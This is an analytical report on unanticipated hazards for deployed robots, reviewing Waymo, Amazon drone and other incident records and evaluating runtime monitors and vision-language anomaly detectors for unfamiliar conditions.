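Suppose the campus team finds before launch that nobody steps out less than 4 metres ahead of the robot. The team concludes that the robot is safe, because it needs at most 3.4 metres to stop, even on wet paving in glare. Over a dry autumn, students learn that the robot also stops when they step out 2.5 metres ahead. On the first wet day it needs 2.6 metres, and it hits, at about 0.5 m/s, a student who has paused in its path. With glare as well, it would hit the student at 1.5 m/s. The students' behaviour has changed since the launch, although the robot and the campus are the same. A software update that made the robot brake later would cause a similar problem, because people would go on relying on the old distance.

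There is little evidence that people do this around robots. Brown and colleagues mention early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors, which is close to the predicted behavior. But in Seoul, after more than a year, people mostly got out of the way, perhaps because they had learned to respond to the horn. People may learn not to move for a robot that stops silently for everyone, so a developer can't assume that they will adapt to every design in the same way.

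None of these researchers followed the same people from a robot's first day until its presence had become routine. Cheon and Shin come closest to observing settled habits, but they have no record of how people behaved at the beginning. They also found that office workers on their way to lunch often treated the robots as a nuisance, while those on their way back tended to find them endearing, and some patted them. *Robots Among Us* counted movements for one hour, and its results could have been quite different before lunch than after it.

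A study of adaptation would need only a modest amount of film. Suppose people step in front of a robot in 1% of encounters during its first month and in 2% a year later. Researchers would need about 2,300 independent encounters from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A robot that passes 200 people a day would have that many encounters in 12 days. Outside researchers would have to return a year later to film again, but a company that had kept its robots' recordings could make the comparison immediately.

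## What incident records of deployed robots show

Companies that run robots in public usually record what the machines do, but outsiders tend to learn about an encounter only after something has gone wrong. The most detailed public accounts are about cars. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and explain how it will address it. In a robotaxi recall, the operator usually changes the software remotely or stops sending cars to certain places, rather than bringing the cars into a garage.

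A useful incident account describes which conditions coincided, what the robot perceived, what it did next and what its operator changed afterwards, but few public accounts cover all four.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. Salado Creek had overflowed onto the road, and the water carried the car away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

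The car had therefore detected the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo described the defect similarly, saying that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. It left the form's space for the cause blank. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, while most water on roads is shallow, so slowing down and driving on would work well on almost every wet day.

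A similar event had already happened in San Antonio on 4 April, when an empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water, according to WPXI.

The recall covered all 3,791 vehicles running the software, whether or not they had driven into water. On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), using weather controls and map changes to restrict service at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy.

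Such a restriction works only if someone knows about the flood before the cars reach it. In Atlanta on 20 May, a weather station recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). Waymo said the streets flooded before the flash-flood advisory went out.

*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) includes an account by one of the newspaper's journalists, who was riding in one of the cars. The car first tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed, jerked to a halt, and got out by itself after five or ten minutes. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although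 cars were getting through in the other.

Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a burst water main. The question matters because weather controls address only flooding caused by weather.

By November, Waymo was better prepared for the weather. It tracked a storm approaching San Francisco and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one of the remaining cars blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere, and Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Reducing the fleet limited the damage but didn't help the cars still on the road.

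### Closed freeway lanes

While Waymo was dealing with floods, its cars were also driving into freeway roadworks. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

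In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The possibility of misplaced priority suggests that a car could recognise the cones and still drive between them because it ranked something else as more dangerous. A passenger told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police pursued it.

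The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone anyway.

The repair didn't prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco briefly used the hard shoulder while trying to get past police who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic.

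The June software had also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The police roadblock may not have met that condition. If so, the update covered the combination that had already caused trouble but not a closely related one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It noted that the latest incidents happened even though Waymo took corrective action after similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the repair at the end of November.

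It is harder to tell whether the June software reduced the risk, because Waymo's filings don't include the cars' freeway mileage. They list 13 incidents over 38 days in spring and 11 over 40 days in autumn, so the daily rate fell by about 20%. The risk per mile fell by about 60% if the cars drove twice as many freeway miles a day in autumn, but rose by about 60% if they drove half as many. The spring list may also be incomplete, since Waymo mentions "other events" without describing them.

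Twelve of the 13 spring incidents happened on two days. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too. The 13 incidents therefore represent perhaps two or three unanticipated situations. They also show how quickly a fleet can repeat a mistake before anyone intervenes.

### School buses and hand signals

Drivers in every American state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped correctly and then drove on while children might still be crossing.

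Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could drive past school buses. Its software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking it, and the car could drive past to get out of the way.

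Both rules make sense, and the old one had apparently done no harm near school buses until the new prediction method was added. A change in the robot, not in its surroundings, triggered the failure. Koopman's warning that a software update can invalidate earlier experience is about this kind of case. The case also fits the University of York's warning about conflicts between tasks, because an analyst who checked "stop for school buses" and "don't block buses" separately could have approved both.

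The explanation doesn't seem to cover every case, though. Atlanta's school district reported six incidents going back to May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one probably happened before the faulty release. Waymo said its engineers had been investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, which implies that the earlier rate wasn't zero.

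Waymo finished repairing faulty software in 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025. Soon afterwards, Austin's school district recorded its 20th school bus safety violation by a Waymo vehicle that school year, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it was examining had happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

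Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or witness, a report, and someone willing to pursue it. The number of stopped buses its cars encountered would be more informative.

A related recall, issued in November 2026, concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May, a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The officer was presumably holding the car back for that vehicle, but the car seems to have followed the order only while it could see the officer.

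| Problem | Waymo's response | Completed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | New software | 17 November 2025 | Most incidents in NHTSA's new inquiry came later |
| Floodwater | Weather and map restrictions | 20 April 2026 | Cars stuck in Atlanta in May and San Francisco in November |
| Freeway construction | New software and more remote assistance | 29 June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 9 November |
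| Hand signals | New software | 6 November 2026 | Too recent to judge |

The last column is evidence against the assumption, common in simple models of testing, that engineers permanently fix each kind of surprise once they have seen it. The repairs may still have helped, since a repair can reduce a problem without ending it.

### Glare, rain, a crane and sand

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could detect poor visibility and respond properly. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million Teslas and followed four crashes in which the software was in use in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Despite its name, the software is a driver-assistance system, and the driver has to supervise it.

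One of the four cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. She had stopped to help with traffic after an earlier crash. Glare from the low sun had contributed to that crash, and it also made the people dealing with it hard to see. The human supervisor was a weaker backup than usual because low sun can dazzle a driver and a camera at the same time.

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain at a test site in Oregon. According to official investigation documents that Bloomberg reported on in 2025, the rain had disturbed the lidar's readings, and a recent software update had made the lidar more sensitive to rain. The drones' software wrongly registered a landing and switched off the motors in mid-air. The MK30 lacked the switches that an earlier model had underneath to confirm contact with the ground. Amazon denied that their absence had caused the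 crashes.

If Bloomberg's account is right, Amazon controlled at least two causes of the failure, the software update and the missing switches, and the rain was the only one it didn't control. The old software might have passed a test in the rain.

Two other MK30s hit the same construction crane in Arizona within minutes of each other in October 2025. Amazon found no fault in the drones and introduced extra inspections of the landscape for obstacles such as cranes. The hazard resembles the campus's new glass door, in that builders changed the surroundings and the people responsible for the robot didn't find out in time. The second collision also resembles the run of cars into the freeway closures, because the second drone flew into a danger that another drone in the fleet had just encountered.

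NASA's Ingenuity helicopter navigated on Mars by tracking ground features with a downward-facing camera, which worked well over pebbly, fairly flat terrain. On 18 January 2024, during its 72nd flight, it was above steep sand ripples with few features to track. Investigators at NASA and the drone maker AeroVironment concluded that navigation errors had probably made the helicopter come down with too much sideways speed. It hit the slope of a ripple, tipped, and broke its rotor blades, so it could no longer fly.

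On level ground, featureless sand might have caused only a small navigation error, and the helicopter might have landed safely. The steep sand ripple would have mattered less if the navigation had been accurate. NASA had planned at most five flights, so by the 72nd it was deliberately using the helicopter far beyond its original mission. This was a reasonable risk because the helicopter couldn't hurt anyone.

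Records of service robots are much sparser. In July 2017, a Knightscope security robot fell into a fountain at an office complex in Washington. The company said the robot had skidded on loose bricks. Steps and water are obvious hazards for a wheeled robot, but an analyst might overlook the possibility that a robot that has located the steps could still fail to stop before them.

A year earlier, another Knightscope robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. His parents said that it knocked him down and ran over his foot. Knightscope said that the robot veered to avoid him and that he ran backwards into it. Knightscope's version is plausible, since a person and a robot can easily dodge into each other's new path, but the company held the sensor recordings that might settle the matter.

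### Were the hazards new?

Sorting these cases by how foreseeable they were requires some judgement, because operators don't publish the analyses they did beforehand. If the software already had a rule or detector for a hazard, somebody had clearly foreseen it.

| Case | Familiar hazard | What came with it | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood | Water on the road | A fast road, where cars slowed but didn't stop | Foreseen, handled badly |
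| Freeway closures | Roadworks | Other hazards that the cars ranked higher | Foreseen, handled badly |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A stopped bus | A rule against blocking buses and new prediction software | Foreseeable, missed |
| Hidden police officer | Hand signals | Traffic in the way | Foreseeable, missed |
| Tesla in Arizona | Low sun | People in the road after a crash | Foreseen, left to the driver |
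| Amazon drones in Oregon | Light rain | More sensitive lidar and no landing switches | Foreseeable, missed |
| Amazon drones in Arizona | A tall obstacle | A crane, there only for a time | Foreseeable, missed |
| Ingenuity | Featureless ground | A steep slope to land on | Foreseen, risk accepted |
| Knightscope fountain | Steps and water | Loose bricks | Foreseeable, missed |

None of the cases clearly belongs in the third group, the interactions that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The school-bus failure comes closest, because predicting it would have required knowing about both an old rule and a new prediction method and realising how they would interact behind a stopped bus. But a test with a stopped bus could have exposed the failure without anyone predicting it.

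Hindsight makes this sorting too harsh on the developers. Any accident looks foreseeable once somebody has described it as "rain plus a sensitive sensor", but the developers had to consider thousands of other combinations that turned out to be harmless. Still, almost anyone's first list of hazards for an American robotaxi would include floods, roadworks and school buses.

In several of the cases, two of the robot's own priorities conflicted in a way that had not been planned for. Waymo's cars had to stop for the bus without blocking it, and avoid both the roadworks and other dangers on the freeway. A list of weather, objects and people would not include such conflicts. Analysts could look for them by checking when each pair of rules would require opposite actions. With 50 rules, a team could review all 1,225 pairs in about 100 hours at five minutes each. However, a learned system may not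 have separate rules to list.

Some incidents happened in simple situations. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. NHTSA officials said that several of the incidents they were investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

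A hazard also stops being unanticipated once the operator has seen it. Waymo listed 24 incidents in freeway closures, and 18 of them happened after its safety committee had started reviewing the Phoenix cases. The Bay Area cars made a somewhat different mistake from the Phoenix cars, but by November Waymo had already issued one recall for cars entering freeway construction zones. Most of these incidents therefore involved a known problem that Waymo had not yet fixed.

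Companies issue recalls when they find a pattern or a clear defect, so repeated hazards are much more likely to appear in the filings than a strange event that happens once. If a fleet faces 100,000 kinds of surprise, almost none will happen often enough to form a pattern. The recall record is good evidence that familiar hazards still cause trouble, but it can't show how often rare or novel ones occur in total.

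### What the records miss

Reporting rules determine much of what the public finds out. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment exempted crashes that injure nobody and cause no more than $1,000 in damage. For driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, the order covers only more serious crashes, for example those that kill somebody or set off an airbag. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, and Tesla has often done so.

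Incidents usually go unreported unless there is a crash. None of the 24 listed freeway incidents involved a collision, and neither did the 12 school-bus citations that Waymo connected to its software fault, but these became public in other ways. The first school-bus inquiry followed a media report, after an Atlanta television station had shown a Waymo driving round a bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). School buses often carry cameras that film passing traffic, and school districts have lawyers who can pursue violations. A robot that regularly passes too close to people on an unfilmed street could do so for years without appearing in any record.

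Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been earlier incidents it hadn't heard about. But it had no figure for how often the cars met a stopped school bus. Suppose they had met 100,000 in a year and passed 30 of them illegally. That would be one failure in 3,333 encounters. The same 30 incidents would be far more alarming if the cars had met only 3,000 stopped buses, because the rate would then be one in 100.

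Operators can also leave out the most important part of an event. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise initially failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. Even an honest filing can be uninformative. Waymo's flood report describes what the car did in one sentence and doesn't give the depth of the water, the car's speed or the car's estimate of either.

Incident records for other robots have wider gaps. Under the general American rules for small drones, an operator has to report a crash that seriously injures somebody or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property. A crash in an empty field need not be reported, even if the same fault could hurt someone over a playground. No comparable national order covers delivery robots on pavements. One student's account of being trapped in a kerb ramp by a delivery robot became public because she spoke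 up and a newspaper printed it.

Waymo has the most cars on the road and files detailed reports, so most of the evidence of its failures comes from Waymo itself. The number of recalls therefore doesn't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than delivery robots, or that Waymo is worse than its competitors.

### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo argues that these incidents should be judged against its overall record. In 2026, the company said its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers noted. It also calculated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians over 170 million miles without a driver, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

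Across 50 million miles of Waymo driving, insurance claims for damage and injury were more than 85% below industry benchmarks, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*. Waymo also publishes crash data that anyone can download and check. NPR reported that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

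The number of crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 as the number of cars grew, but the crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

Critics mostly question what Waymo compares its cars with. The human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars without automatic braking, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober adult in a new car. Police never hear about many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and overestimating them makes Waymo's cars look safer by comparison. A fair comparison also has to account for roads and weather. If Waymo suspends its service during a flood, for example, the comparison has to leave out human crashes in that flood.

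Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about two in 170 million miles. Even if a fleet had no deaths over that distance, we could not conclude with 95% confidence that its rate was below that of human drivers, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.8 per 100 million miles. The evidence on injuries is much stronger because injuries are more common.

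For unanticipated interactions, the biggest weakness of the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is that it counts only crashes. When cars entered closed lanes or passed school buses without hitting anyone, those trips added crash-free miles to Waymo's record. The average also comes mostly from ordinary streets, so it is a poor measure of the risk to construction workers. Waymo could therefore be right that its cars crash much less than people do, while California was also right to call their freeway driving an "imminent hazard".

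The miles were also driven with many versions of the software, so a fault like the one near school buses can appear with a single release and barely change an average taken over several years.

Comparing a robot with a person in a single situation avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the company, the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. But the modeled driver started at the same speed as the car, and a careful parent who saw double-parked cars outside a school might already have been driving at 10 mph.

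## Tests of whether a robot can recognise unfamiliar conditions

Bloomberg reported that Amazon's drones in Oregon crashed after relying on lidar readings that rain had disturbed. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether a robot's assumptions still hold, might have prevented the crashes by checking whether the lidar readings made sense. But conditions can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a monitor that detects one of them may miss the others.

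### What a monitor has to detect

A robot may leave its operational design domain (ODD), for example when snow starts to fall on a robot designed for rain. It may receive an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike a learned component's training data. A familiar object may also take on a new meaning, which researchers call a semantic anomaly. The usual example is a lorry carrying traffic lights to a building site.

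*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) represents the ODD as a region within everything a robot could meet, and the data its learned component can handle as a smaller region inside the ODD. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD of a car developed for Europe. The glare from the campus's glass door lies inside the ODD but outside the smaller region, because the ODD permits low sun at dusk but no training image contained that reflection. Such gaps are hard to avoid. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions.

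The lorry lies inside both boundaries, because lorries and traffic lights are both common. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) shows photographs of similar cases, including a moon that looks like a traffic light and a stop sign on a billboard. A car could correctly detect the sign on the billboard and still be wrong to stop for it.

### Measuring the edge of the ODD

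The most direct way to detect that a robot has left its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for, is to measure each condition and compare it with a limit. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) applies this method to a self-parking car. The paper divides rain into three levels, with heavy rain starting at 0.77 cm an hour, and fog into five levels by visibility. A network of linked probabilities then uses live readings to estimate how far the car's object detector can be trusted.

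The limits of a car's operational design domain (ODD) can depend on each other, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also had software learn combined rules from simulated drives. For one range of light, fog and sun angle, a rule puts the car inside the ODD up to about 44 km/h and outside it at higher speeds. Somebody still has to check such rules, because they can contradict each other. At 60 km/h in 1 cm of rain an hour, one published rule puts the car outside the ODD and another puts it inside.

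Often the robot can't measure a condition directly and has to use a proxy. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's operational design domain sets a maximum rainfall, but the car's only rain sensor is the one that controls its windscreen wipers. The car therefore treats the switch to fast wiping as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the maximum. Spray from a lorry on a dry day would presumably also trigger fast wiping, and the car would then wrongly register that it had reached the limit.

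In another of their examples, a drone's ODD allows wind below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but the drone uses a single limit of 12 km/h. The margin allows for a noisy or slow sensor. It offers less protection against gusts, because a gust of 25 km/h can occur during a light breeze.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider at least four cases of boundary recognition. In each case, developers must ask whether the robot could recognise the boundary too early or too late (timeliness), register a boundary that isn't there or miss one that is (accuracy), or keep its conclusion for too short or too long a time (hysteresis). Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot can't tell exactly when it has left its ODD. The dangers in the last column are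 hypothetical.

| Case | Weather | Possible danger |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the boundary from inside | Rain turns to sleet | The robot recognises the change too late to reach firm ground |
| Crossing it | Sleet turns to snow | The robot takes the snow for sleet and keeps working |
| Approaching it from outside | Snow becomes wetter | The robot takes the wet snow for sleet and restarts too soon |
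| Re-entering | Snow turns back to sleet | The robot repeatedly stops and restarts |

Suppose the robot uses air temperature as a proxy for snow. Snow can fall when the air is slightly above freezing, so a cautious team might have the robot stop below 3°C. If successive readings are 3.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 and 3.2°C, the robot changes state four times. If it restarts only above 5°C, it changes state once, but it also stands idle through a lot of harmless cold rain.

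Testing can check only some points along a boundary like this, so Hawkins and colleagues say simulation and analysis may also be needed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests tracking how often the robot fails to detect snowfall after launch. That requires an independent record of when it snowed on a particular field, which a weather station ten miles away may not provide.

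An ODD monitor can't help prevent the campus collision because it happens inside the ODD. A monitor that detected the glare could help, but only if it did so early enough for the robot to slow down before the child stepped out.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement between a robot's sensors or models can indicate unfamiliar conditions. If an ultrasonic sensor detects something a metre ahead but the lidar detects open space, at least one of them is wrong, possibly because there is a glass door. Engineers can also train several models for the same job and measure how much their outputs differ. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) compares its own detector with one based on disagreement among three models. However, models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

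Other monitors measure distance in a learned feature space. A vision model converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, with similar lists for images it treats as similar. The monitor groups the features from successful runs and measures how far each new image's features lie from the nearest group. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar image.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) computes a novelty score by feeding the features into two neural networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on images from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two outputs, which is small for familiar images and grows for unfamiliar ones because the second network was not trained on them.

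A second score is based on what the robot plans to do. The robot can generate many possible plans for the same moment. Differences between them aren't necessarily a bad sign, because a robot may sensibly pass an obstacle on either side. The score therefore stays low if the plans fall into a few tight clusters, and rises if they scatter.

A learned monitor may fail in unfamiliar conditions, like any other learned component. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such monitors for this reason, noting that they would need separate assurance and their own operational design domain.

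### Choosing the threshold

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Conformal prediction is one way to set it using only data from normal runs. In the surgical-robot tests, researchers recorded 19 successful runs, noted the highest score in each, and used the highest of those 19 scores as the threshold. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold and sets off a false alarm is 1 in 20, or 5%.

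More generally, with *n* normal runs and a permitted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of the runs' highest scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. At least a fraction 1 − *α* of new normal runs should then stay below the threshold, which is the coverage guarantee. Lower false-alarm rates require more normal runs, with at least 99 needed for a rate of 1% and at least 9,999 for 1 in 10,000.

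The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new run with any recorded run would not change the probabilities. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that real robots tend to break this assumption, because successive readings resemble each other, parts wear, sensors drift and the surroundings change. A campus team that calibrated its monitor in September would have no guarantee in November, even though it might need the monitor more by then.

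*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that, even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration runs. A team has only one set, and if it contains 19 runs, there is about a 14% chance that the resulting threshold will flag more than 10% of normal runs.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. To guarantee that the monitor detects failures, developers would need examples of failures or assumptions about what they look like, and they have neither for unanticipated interactions.

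### Tests on robots

Römer and colleagues tested their monitor on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The simulated tasks were sorting blocks, stacking them and pushing a T-shaped object into place. In the real tasks, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair. To cause failures, the researchers changed conditions such as the size of the blocks and the chair's starting position. They calibrated the monitor on 50 successful runs of each simulated task and 10 of each real one.

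They compared several ways of setting the thresholds and combining the two scores. Alarm times are shares of the time allowed for the task.

| An alarm requires | Threshold | Failed runs detected | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Simpler, with no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

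Römer and colleagues emphasise the 91%, but it comes from the threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. The conformal band flagged an average of 16% of successful runs, across permitted rates that ranged from 1% to 10% and averaged 5.5%. One likely reason for the excess is that the test included successful runs in altered conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers also used the same ten runs for training and calibration, although the strict form of the guarantee requires separate sets, and ten runs are too few to support a limit below about 9%.

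Performance depended heavily on the task. The average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs not flagged was 96% for pushing the chair but only 66% for sorting blocks, compared with 50% for guessing. The novelty score does worse by itself. In the real-world tests in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), it flagged about 60% of successful runs.

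These tests are too small to support the claims a developer might want to make. The surgical-robot researchers used 20 successful runs per task to measure false alarms. Even if none of the 20 set off an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The researchers defined delay sensibly, as the time from the start of the failure until the monitor finished computing its first alarm. Without this definition, a monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would appear very fast.

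### Asking a model whether the scene is odd

None of these scores is well suited to cases like the lorry carrying traffic lights, so researchers have turned to language models, which have learned a lot about where things normally belong. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) used an object detector to list what was in a simulated scene and a language model to judge whether the list made sense. This worked much better than two statistical monitors. But the detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, and the language model had no image to check.

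Brusnicki and colleagues asked 32 vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, whether real traffic scenes were anomalous. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 85% of the time, but it missed 30% of the anomalies and took 25 seconds per image. Asking another model to describe the road, signs, moving objects and weather before answering raised its detection rate from 62% to 90%, using five queries and about 18 seconds. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

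Brusnicki and colleagues then used a large model's answers, partly corrected by people, to train a model small enough to run in a car. It was faster and more accurate than the large models, but it had the advantage of training on images from the same collection as the test. The models had the most difficulty with unusual weather and lighting.

A model can reach the correct verdict without recognising the problem. According to *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classified a vehicle carrying a traffic light as anomalous because the vehicle was out of line. It mentioned the traffic light only to note that its colour was unclear. A test that scored only the verdicts would count this as a success.

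In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested a model on video clips made for the British driving theory test. The model judged five seconds of video at a time. They also tried storing the model's internal numbers less precisely to speed it up.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge what the car does instead of how odd the scene looks. Their model uses the start of a clip to predict whether a driver should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with the car's actual movement. Driving past a stop sign painted on a billboard is therefore normal. Anomalies include braking hard for that sign and driving over a fire hose in use.

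| Monitor | Test material | Anomalies detected | Normal cases flagged | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brusnicki and colleagues, small trained model | 1,020 road photographs | 91% | 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 16-bit version | Driving-test clips | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| Runwal and colleagues, 4-bit version (NF4) | Driving-test clips | 11% | 10% | 0.4 s |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 235 computer-generated clips | 77% | 12% | About 47 s |

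The 4-bit version missed 59 of 66 hazards. Its overall accuracy was still higher than the 16-bit version's, 69% against 60%, because most of the clips were normal and it classified nearly everything as normal. On still photographs, it had done slightly better than an 8-bit version. A developer who compressed the model after testing it on photographs might not notice that the monitor now missed most hazards.

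Runwal and colleagues say that their system meets its goal of 80% precision (the share of alarms that are real) and falls only 13 points short of its goal of 90% detection. But the precision figure comes from testing the 4-bit version on photographs, and the detection figure comes from testing the 16-bit version on video, where only 38% of that version's alarms were real.

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor was also much worse at detecting one kind of mistake, which the overall detection rate doesn't show. In a closely related version of their test, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard. Ignoring a hazard is usually more dangerous. A car travelling at 15 metres per second would also cover about 700 metres before the monitor produced a verdict. The monitor judges movements that have already happened, so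 it would have to judge planned movements to prevent an accident. Adejumo and colleagues fairly describe the work as an exploratory test on recordings.

### Why most alarms may be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar moments are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of unfamiliar moments and flags 1% of familiar ones, and that one moment in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million moments:

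| | Moments | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the share of moments that are unfamiliar, the chance that an alarm is real is *db*/(*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Half the alarms in this example would be real if the monitor flagged only about one familiar moment in 10,500.

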